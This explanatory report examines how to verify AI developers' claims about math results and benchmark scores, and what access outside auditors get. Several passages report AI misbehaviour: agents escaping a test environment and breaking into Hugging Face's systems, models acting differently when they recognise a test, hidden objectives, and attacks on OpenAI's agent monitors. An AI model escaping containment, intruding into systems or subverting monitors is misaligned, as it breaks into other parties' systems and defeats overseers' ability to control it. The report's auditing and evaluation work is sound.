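The Navier–Stokes agents had much more help than that. OpenAI's staff encouraged them to explore different approaches, used Codex to pass the most useful insights between groups, and switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through. OpenAI disclosed all this. Given that help, "produced by an internal OpenAI system" is a fair description only if the system includes the people running it.

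### Failures and costs

In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had used Gemini, Google's model, on 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open. Gemini solved four (about 0.6%) and found old solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 out of 353 (about 2.5%). If the teams had published only the solutions, readers would not have known how many attempts failed.

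Suppose a model solves each problem with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of solving at least one of n problems is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, a model that tries 700 problems will solve at least one 99.9% of the time, and about seven on average. So if a developer tried one problem and the model solved it, a success rate as low as 1% is hard to believe. If the developer tried 700 and the model solved one, the rate is probably below 1%. The theorem is equally true in both cases, and the announcement could be worded the same way.

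Failed attempts also raise the cost of each solution. OpenAI said that the tokens needed for its ten August results would cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 per result. Tokens are the chunks of text that models read and write, and developers charge by the token. Willison (2026), who read the $2,000 as a price per problem, noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. If it had tried 100 problems at an average of $200 each and solved only these ten, each solution would have cost $2,000. OpenAI also called the ten "a selection", so it may have left out successes as well as failures.

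The DeepMind team that tried 353 problems reported a cost of "a few hundred dollars" per problem. If that means $300 for every problem it attempted, the nine solutions cost an average of nearly $12,000 each.

The work on Navier–Stokes was on a much larger scale. It used about 130 billion output tokens, and the winning group had around 10,000 agents running at once. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That is thousands of times the advertised cost of an August result, so a mathematician with a $200 budget can learn very little from this work about what to expect.

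### Who chose the problem

Developers can also make a model look good by choosing problems that suit it, even if they report every failure. Erdős problems are mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do relatively well. They range from neglected curiosities to famous conjectures. The DeepMind team limited its 353 problems to ones that people had already written in formal logic.

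Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, tested models on problems that the developer had not chosen. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics papers, filtered out those that seemed not to be open, and drew 200 at random, one per paper. GPT-5.6 Sol tried each with a simple prompt and proposed a proof or counterexample for 82. Stronger models then tried the rest, raising the total to 125. The median cost of each pass was under $2. Another instance of the same model reviewed the proposed answers and accepted 84%, but no experts checked them.

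Those figures make open conjectures look remarkably easy, and some of them were. One model refuted a graph theory conjecture using a graph with a single point, which it labelled a "literal counterexample". Another answer used the trivial group, which has only one element. The mathematicians who wrote these conjectures had probably forgotten to exclude such cases. Of the counterexamples from the first two passes that survived review, a model classified roughly 60% as ones a specialist would routinely try.

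GPT-6 Astra Pro was run last and proposed answers for 17 of the 92 conjectures still unresolved, about 18%. Astra solved 3% of the Erdős problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. The comparison is rough, since that benchmark required Lean proofs and the settings differed, but much of the gap probably comes from differences between the problems. "Solved an open problem" can describe anything from a minor correction to a paper to a theorem that people had wanted for eighty years.

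### First Proof

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians started a test that avoids several of these difficulties. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) poses ten questions from their own research. They had solved each one with a proof of about five pages or less, and had never put the answers online or presented them in a talk. They posted the answers in encrypted form, gave everyone about a week to try the questions, and published the answers on February 13. The companies hadn't chosen the questions and couldn't look up the answers, and everyone knew that there were ten questions.

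The organisers did not control how much human help or computing went into the answers. They also had no formal grading scheme, so the scores came from informal discussion among experts. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct. Google DeepMind's agent, Aletheia, seemed to have six, but experts disagreed about whether one was valid. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said the round had taught them how hard these answers can be to check. Daniel Litt, who wasn't involved, complained that the models overstate the results they cite and bury crucial mistakes in tedious calculations.

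Together, the two companies solved about eight problems at least partially. The best public models had solved two in the organisers' tests, and outside groups that combined several models added only one more. The companies may have had better models, better software around them, or help from mathematicians. Google said its method involved "absolutely no human intervention". OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems it had presented the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment", and that its process was not a properly controlled evaluation. Its score of five out of ten therefore doesn't show how often a single attempt would succeed.

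Even the one-week window didn't rule out outside help. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos describe getting apparent solutions to two problems by prompting repeatedly and having models audit each other's work. During a literature search, one model found a recent write-up of a theorem very close to what it needed. The three suspected that the write-up came from another competitor, and told their models not to use anything from 2026.

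*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round in which the organisers ran the tests themselves. They gave four AI systems ten new problems in a single run, with a 24-hour limit and no further interaction, then recorded the cost and published the logs. While choosing the problems, they had tried them only on models whose providers agreed to keep no data, whereas in the first round OpenAI could retain their test chats for 30 days.

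Thirty experts graded the solutions, which were labelled with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger to hide which system had written them. At least two experts read each solution. For 7 of the 10 problems, at least one of the four systems produced a solution that needed no more than minor revisions. One system solved a problem about random differential equations with a new approach that impressed the referees, but no system made much progress on Larry Guth's geometry problem.

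The experts also found copying that a check for correctness alone would have missed. Richard Schwartz had adapted one problem from his own published theorem about paper Möbius bands and wrote beforehand that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed". Three systems solved it, all by translating his proof. Some followed it closely enough to reuse his labels T, B, D and H, and two of the three did not cite the paper.

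ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given one prompt per problem, solved four problems at a cost of about $12 per problem. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system that is built mainly on the same model, calls it many times and checks the results. That system solved six problems at about $350 per problem. The extra computing therefore solved two more problems at roughly thirty times the cost per problem, though a technical fault prevented ProofCouncil from answering one question.

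The second round included only models that the public could already use, so its results couldn't explain why OpenAI and Google had done so much better in February. It also couldn't test the kind of unreleased model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof three months later. To test a model like that, the organisers would need the developer to let them run it before release.

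## Checking benchmark scores and test results

Most claims about what a model can do rest on a test score, which comes with no proof that others can check. The score depends on both the model and how the test was run, so a developer can report it honestly and still give the wrong impression.

### How a score is made

If a benchmark's questions or answers were in a model's training data, the model's score partly measures memory. This problem is called *contamination*. In 2024 researchers wrote GSM1k, a new set of grade-school maths problems designed to match an older, widely used set. *Why the Leaderboard Lies* reports that several families of models scored materially lower on the new problems, and that models more prone to reproducing the old questions word for word tended to drop further. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a new hacking test from software vulnerabilities of the previous three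 months, in case the model had learned about older ones in training, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor.

The tester then has to get the model to perform well, and this step, called elicitation, can greatly change the score. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. With the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000. With the other, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores and treats them as measures of different things. The first shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the second shows what Astra can do with features its developer designed for it. OpenAI's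 launch page gave the 99.9% score.

Scores on simple tests depend less on how the test is run. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, tried different prompts and settings on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. One model's average ranged from 74% to 80%, which could easily be chance. But on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark where models work as agents, changing the software around the model moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Anthropic found that the computer running the test also matters, because a brief spike in memory use can shut down a coding test that the model would otherwise have passed.

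Benchmark reports should also state how many attempts the model had at each problem. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath 32 times. The model solved 29% of the problems in a single attempt and 46% at least once in 32 attempts. The higher figure helps show what the model can solve, but someone who asks only once should expect the lower one. Benefiting from repeated attempts also requires a way to recognise the right answer.

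Benchmark scores can be wrong because of ordinary software faults. *Every Eval Ever* describes a rerun of three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public collection of tests. On one benchmark, the official records contained empty answers from a model called Pythia, which had scored zero. When the researchers ran Pythia again, it produced answers, though most were wrong. The software serving the model had caused the original zeros.

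Finally, a published score depends on which figure the developer chooses to report. OpenAI changed several figures on Astra's launch page after publishing it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the FrontierMath score listed for a rival, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's own hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates. Noise plausibly explains the small changes, but a ten-point drop in a competitor's score is hard to explain that way.

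Comparisons with rivals are often the least reliable numbers in an announcement. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights, found that 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Only eight reran the competing models under one setup. The source of a copied score can matter a lot. *Rufus-Air* (2026) notes that the same version of GPT-OSS-120B scored 58.29 on a conversation test in an Nvidia report and 45.34 on the test owner's leaderboard.

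### Reporting the best of many

Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model's true accuracy is 50%. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the model's score and its true accuracy, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Now suppose a developer makes ten variants that are all exactly this good, tests each one once and publishes the highest score. If the variants' errors are independent, the highest score will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the developer will report about 55.4% on average. The extra 5.4 points come from luck, and the winning variant would score 50% on average on a fresh test.

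The ten variants' errors are probably correlated, since the variants all answer the same questions and come from similar training. If the correlation is ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

| Equal variants tested | Average gain if errors are independent | Average gain if their correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 5.4 points | 3.8 points |
| 50 | 8.0 points | 5.6 points |

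Even a small gain can decide who holds a record. In 2025, GPT-5 Pro took first place on FrontierMath's hardest tier by one problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes that lead as not statistically significant.

Choosing the best setting for one model works the same way. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with the more generous harness, and scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. OpenAI's draft for journalists gave 98.6%, the score at maximum effort. OpenAI probably switched to the best of the six scores for the published page. It disclosed that it reports the best effort level, and the choice added little more than a percentage point here.

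### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that shows users two anonymous answers to their prompt and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one model beats the other. Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025) that a few companies had tested many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena without having to publish all the scores. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs.

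Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could help. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The team also simulated the gain from picking the best of many variants, but the paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the simulated gains came from an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It also says that any developer could test variants, under a policy public since March 2024, and that the ratings of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

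LMArena is right that 1052 and 1069 are statistically indistinguishable, but this supports the critics' main point. A company that picks the higher number gets credit for noise. The margins of about 20 points in that experiment imply a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 equal variants would look about 20 points too good at the moment of selection. Fresh votes would correct this, though perhaps only after the launch publicity. The critics' 100 points is almost certainly too high for variants of equal quality. (Singh and many of the co-authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.)

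LMArena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison thought this didn't solve the problem, because a company could still test dozens of models and reveal only the best one's score. The policy also didn't always work. When Meta's Maverick reached second place in April 2025, users found it worse than its rank suggested. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users could get.

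LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in after release. This is a sensible way to correct for luck. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to go further by limiting developers to perhaps three private variants at a time and permanently publishing every score.

### FrontierMath and the missing disclosure

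Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of original, unpublished problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it. The dispute began with the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, which reported that most contributors had believed the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a planned holdout set. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3, a model with a record score on the benchmark. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with contributors, and said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material.

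Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was accurate. But he said Epoch "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model", The Decoder reported. The holdout set he wanted to use was still in development.

Epoch later published the kind of comparison he had in mind. In the three easier tiers, OpenAI had all 290 private problems but the solutions to only 237. In Tier 4, the hardest, it had 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should do better on the problems whose solutions it held. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results for GPT-5.4 Pro:

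| | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and the larger one is the opposite of what a leak would produce, which is mildly reassuring. But the first gap has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so the test could easily miss a real ten-point advantage. OpenAI also had the questions for the held-out problems in the easier tiers, and could in principle have paid mathematicians to answer them.

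In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's questions. On June 12 Epoch released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, changes that affected 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores from before and after that date are not comparable, because a model could lose marks on the old version for a correct answer.

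OpenAI helped expose the errors. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese outlet also known as QbitAI, says that OpenAI found more mistakes than expected while testing, and that Epoch then began an independent audit. AI models screened the problems and mathematicians reviewed them. The independent audit was important because a developer is most likely to notice the errors that lower its own model's score.

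By September 2026 Epoch considered Tier 4 saturated. Astra had solved 40 of the 41 private problems (97.6%), including the last one that no AI had solved before. The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%. OpenAI's access to the answers now seems unnecessary to explain its high scores, since Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 90.2% and Anthropic had no such access.

A model can reach the correct answer by an easier route than intended, so judging its method takes someone who can read the solution as well as mark the answer. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about, which let it skip much of the intended work. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

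### Two gold medals, graded differently

On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The model had solved five of the six problems under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later.

The companies used different graders. OpenAI recruited three former medallists. Its announcement, which Willison quotes, says that they marked each proof independently and settled the scores once they all agreed. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's solutions. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind argued that nobody could claim a gold-medal score without using the organisers' marking guideline, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other*.

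The objection mattered because both models scored 35 out of 42, which Scientific American notes was the minimum for gold. If an official marker had taken off one point, OpenAI's model would have earned silver. But OpenAI posted the proofs online, so any mathematician could mark them. The critics described in TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* therefore go too far in saying the claim could not be verified.

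The timing of OpenAI's announcement caused more ill feeling, though it doesn't affect the score. Another competitor, Harmonic, said the Olympiad's board had asked participating companies to wait until July 28. OpenAI, which had not joined the official process, said it had permission to publish when it did.

In a post quoted by The Sizzle, Terence Tao warned more broadly against simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, without "a controlled test methodology that was not self-selected by the competing teams". Even an official marker sees only the proofs a company submits, and can't tell how many others the company discarded or how much computing it used. Outsiders couldn't repeat either test at the time, because neither company had released its model.

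### How often outside reruns agree

Outsiders who have rerun popular tests on released models have mostly got scores close to the developers'. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs for eight models from eight developers, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and no gap was statistically significant. For the seven models whose developers had published a score, the published figure was on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's. Standard errors were two to three points per model, so the study could have detected large exaggerations but not a habit of adding a point or two.

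A larger study from 2026, "Close, But How Close?", found an even smaller bias. On average, developers' scores were about 0.2 points higher than outside measurements of the same model on the same benchmark. However, only 15 benchmarks had enough data, and the study relied on AI to match the records. *How We Built This* explains the study's method.

Developers don't seem to inflate these benchmark scores systematically, but two reports of the same measurement may differ widely. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. This is compatible with an average gap near zero, because large gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. Many of the differences probably also come from setups that "Close, But How Close?"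 tried to screen out.

Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. The reassuring comparisons therefore come from a small and unrepresentative part of the record, mostly well-known models on popular tests. They also can't detect contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will score just as well when an outsider runs the test.

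Small changes in benchmark scores can change how models rank. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether office agents stay within their permissions, reports a rerun of part of its evaluation on five recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. No model's overall score moved by more than 1.33 points, but first and second place swapped.

Outsiders can also choose different tests. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent" model. On the same day, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 on a general index, the same as its predecessor and five points behind Fable 5.1. This makes OpenAI's overall claim look doubtful, since it depends heavily on which benchmarks are compared, but it doesn't make any of OpenAI's scores false.

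### What would make scores easier to trust

A held-out test, whose questions and answers the developer has not seen, is the best protection against contamination. However, few people can find the mistakes in a secret test. Errors in FrontierMath remained for about nineteen months. Held-out tests also tend to be small. Once a tester sends the questions to a model on the developer's servers, they stay secret only if the developer keeps no copy or doesn't use it.

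Organisers can commit to their answers by publishing them in encrypted form before testing, as First Proof did. This proves that nobody changed the answers after seeing what the models wrote, but the answers may still be wrong, and the questions cannot be reused once the decryption key is public. Developers could make a similar commitment by naming the model version, the settings and the number of runs before testing. That would prevent them from reporting only the best of ten official runs, but they could still run the test privately first and commit to the variant that did well. A rule that every score must be published works better when someone other than the developer runs the test.

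Outside evaluators can rerun a benchmark with the developer's own harness to check whether the reported score is accurate, or with a neutral harness to check whether the model still shows the ability under different conditions. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one agent benchmark between its own interface and the standard one. Developers who want others to reproduce their scores should therefore release the harness along with the score.

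Published transcripts would let readers find shortcuts, grading errors and failed attempts. But they also reveal the questions, so Epoch recommends its public FrontierMath problems to anyone who wants to inspect a run in detail. Transcripts may also omit some of the model's work. ARC Prize could not see the reasoning that Astra carried from one request to the next, even though preserving it raised the score by 37 points.

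A stated computing budget makes it harder to raise a score by quietly spending more on computing. FrontierMath allows up to a million tokens per question, while Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark of Erdős problems allows $300 per problem. The choice of unit affects how models compare. Astra launched at 2.5 times its predecessor's price per token, so $300 buys 60% fewer tokens, but Artificial Analysis found that Astra needed only a third as many tokens as its predecessor for coding tasks. On those tasks, a token limit would favour Astra, while a dollar limit would leave the two models roughly level.

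## Access to the evidence

Anyone who pays for GPT-6 Astra can rerun a public benchmark on it. Checking how OpenAI trained the model, or what the model does inside the company, requires records that only OpenAI has. Assessors have to negotiate for those records, and what they get determines which claims they can test.

### What each kind of access can settle

With only public documents, an assessor can check whether a company's argument is consistent and whether the company published what it promised to, but can't confirm the figures or see what a summary leaves out. In August 2026, Anthropic stated in a public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high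 than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may well have been true, but it hid how unsure Anthropic was that the speed-up was below two.

Testers who can send prompts to a model need only one counterexample to refute a claim that it never does something. They can also estimate how often it succeeds at tasks they choose. They learn less about dangerous abilities, because when a model refuses to help design a weapon, they can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

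Testers can use a version of the model without safeguards to measure what it could do for someone who had got past its refusals and filters. But that version doesn't show how hard the safeguards are to get past, so testers also need the version that customers use.

An assessor with access to a model's internal workings can examine its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while handling a prompt). The assessor can search the activations for signs that the model recognises a test, or retrain the model slightly to bring out hidden abilities. Finding one refutes a claim that the model has none, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence for that claim, since the methods for interpreting activations are still crude.

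Training records can show whether a benchmark's answers were in the training data and whether training rewarded bad behaviour. They may also include earlier versions of the model. Those versions mattered in 2026, when autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. However, training records reveal little about what a model does once people start using it.

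Assessors need data on internal deployment, because developers often use their most capable models themselves long before releasing them. Assessors can use logs from this period to refute a claim that a developer's agents have never attempted something forbidden, but logs that show no attempt are reassuring only if the monitoring would probably have caught one. Assessors can also test the monitoring. In a list of its recent work, METR says that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

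Interviews with staff mostly help assessors learn what else to ask for. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says of employees, "They tell you what you're missing." An employee can explain why a test was dropped or mention an incident that no report covers. But employees can be mistaken or cautious, so an assessor still needs records to establish what happened.

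### Why queries alone are weak evidence

Casper and others made the standard case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). *Black-box* access means that the auditor sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so a black-box auditor finds failures largely by guesswork. *White-box* access lets the auditor examine the model's internals, calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a failure, and retrain the model to test what it is capable of. Internals may also help explain a failure, which matters when a developer says it has fixed one, because the fix may have only blocked the prompts the auditor reported without removing the cause.

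Casper and others also wanted what they called "outside-the-box" access, such as access to code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results. A 2026 classification of access levels by Charnock and others includes black-box, white-box and intermediate "grey-box" access to the model, information about training data and safety, and the time evaluators get. Time matters because even full access to a model's weights is of little use to a team that must report in three days.

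Evaluation awareness has strengthened the argument since 2024. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, extra queries measure its behaviour in tests more precisely but don't show how it behaves elsewhere.

The experimental evidence mostly supports deeper access, though less decisively than the argument implies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which teams tried to discover an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not. But the paper also cites work in which deception detectors that used a model's internals only slightly outperformed those that read its text.

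### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues asked how far more queries or more computing power can make up for an auditor's limited access to a model. They varied the depth of access (ℓ), the number of queries (n) and the auditor's computing power (p). They represented the auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network trained to do the audit, and used its number of parameters as p. For each combination, they recorded the best performance they could get, P(ℓ, n, p). If little access with many queries performs as well as more access with fewer queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

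In one experiment, the auditor had to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. Here the number of queries and the size of the probe mattered more than access to the model's internals.

Suppose a model approves about half the applicants in each group, and a fairness auditor estimates the gap in approval rates from the model's decisions on 50 people per group. The standard error of the estimate is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. With 5,000 people per group, it falls to one point. The error comes mostly from having too few cases, and inspecting the model's internals is an indirect way to reduce it. So if a company refuses to show the auditor its model's internals, the auditor can reasonably ask for many more queries instead.

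That trade fails when the auditor suspects cheating. In another experiment, the auditor had to detect when a developer had secretly replaced the model's response to a query with its response to a different input. An auditor who sees only outputs may miss the swap if the response is plausible. Access to the model's internals was decisive, and the layers closest to the input helped most, presumably because they preserve the most information about which input the model processed.

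In a third experiment, the auditor had to detect lies by four language models. Most of the benefit of access came from the first hidden layer the auditor could see, and deeper layers added little. When the probe's training data didn't include the kind of lie being tested, more access didn't always help, but more computing power did.

These results show that the right level of access depends on the claim, but they don't establish how much each level would help with frontier models. The first two experiments used tiny classifiers, and the four language models had 24 to 72 billion parameters and freely available weights. The measured performance is also a lower bound, since a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

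### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders who investigated a serious incident got very little access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

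In September 2026, as public concern over the breach grew, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive such access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

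| Assessor and host | What the assessor examines | Staff and duration | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Six people, with no end date announced | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI may request redactions; special rule for what employees say |
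| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a further test of its monitors planned | Not announced | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Redactions; no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Not announced | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

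Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's six people at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, and compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners in large banks. Unlike those examiners, whom a bank can't dismiss, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

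OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo gets selected models and intermediate versions, training data, test results and monitoring records for this work. METR can choose its priorities within the one training run it studies. Transluce gets a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their unedited written reasoning and many transcripts from past training and tests.

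This is a large improvement on six days and seven questions, but it isn't what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

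Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. That conclusion seems right. Narrow access can still be enough to test a precisely stated claim, and Apollo's four claims are unusually precise. But it can't lead an assessor to a problem that neither side thought of when they agreed the scope. Transluce can request more access as it works. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

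Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels that can be used to roughly rank these agreements. The lowest level matches the best practice of January 2026. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. METR's position at Anthropic is probably closest to the second level. Some of the OpenAI assessments examine their subject in depth, but none covers the whole company. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which is a problem for a six-week study of models that may change within days.

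### What assessors may publish

An assessor may see evidence but be unable to share it. According to Сизов, Anthropic can make METR remove only information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

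Anthropic had broader rights to redact METR's November report on its research. It could remove any non-public information, and the report was heavily redacted. METR began the work in August, two months before Anthropic announced the narrower categories, so the report probably followed older terms. The next major report will show how much the new terms change. METR could still disclose in November which conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

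Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information because the material was too sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, as the public does.

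OpenAI's agreements restrict publication in other ways. Transluce controls the content of its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This gap is serious because a company's most capable models are often unreleased. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. The committee can act on a bad result, but outsiders may never learn of it.

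Under an unusual rule, Apollo can't publish what an employee mentions in conversation, such as that a monitor was switched off for a week, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the project.

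These rights let readers tell which conclusions have published support and which they have to take on trust, but they don't let anyone check the latter. An assessor can partly remedy this by reading the full document and judging the redactions. METR (2026) did this for an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, considering among other things how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were convincing. Such a review makes it harder for a developer to hide bad news by claiming confidentiality, provided the assessor is independent.

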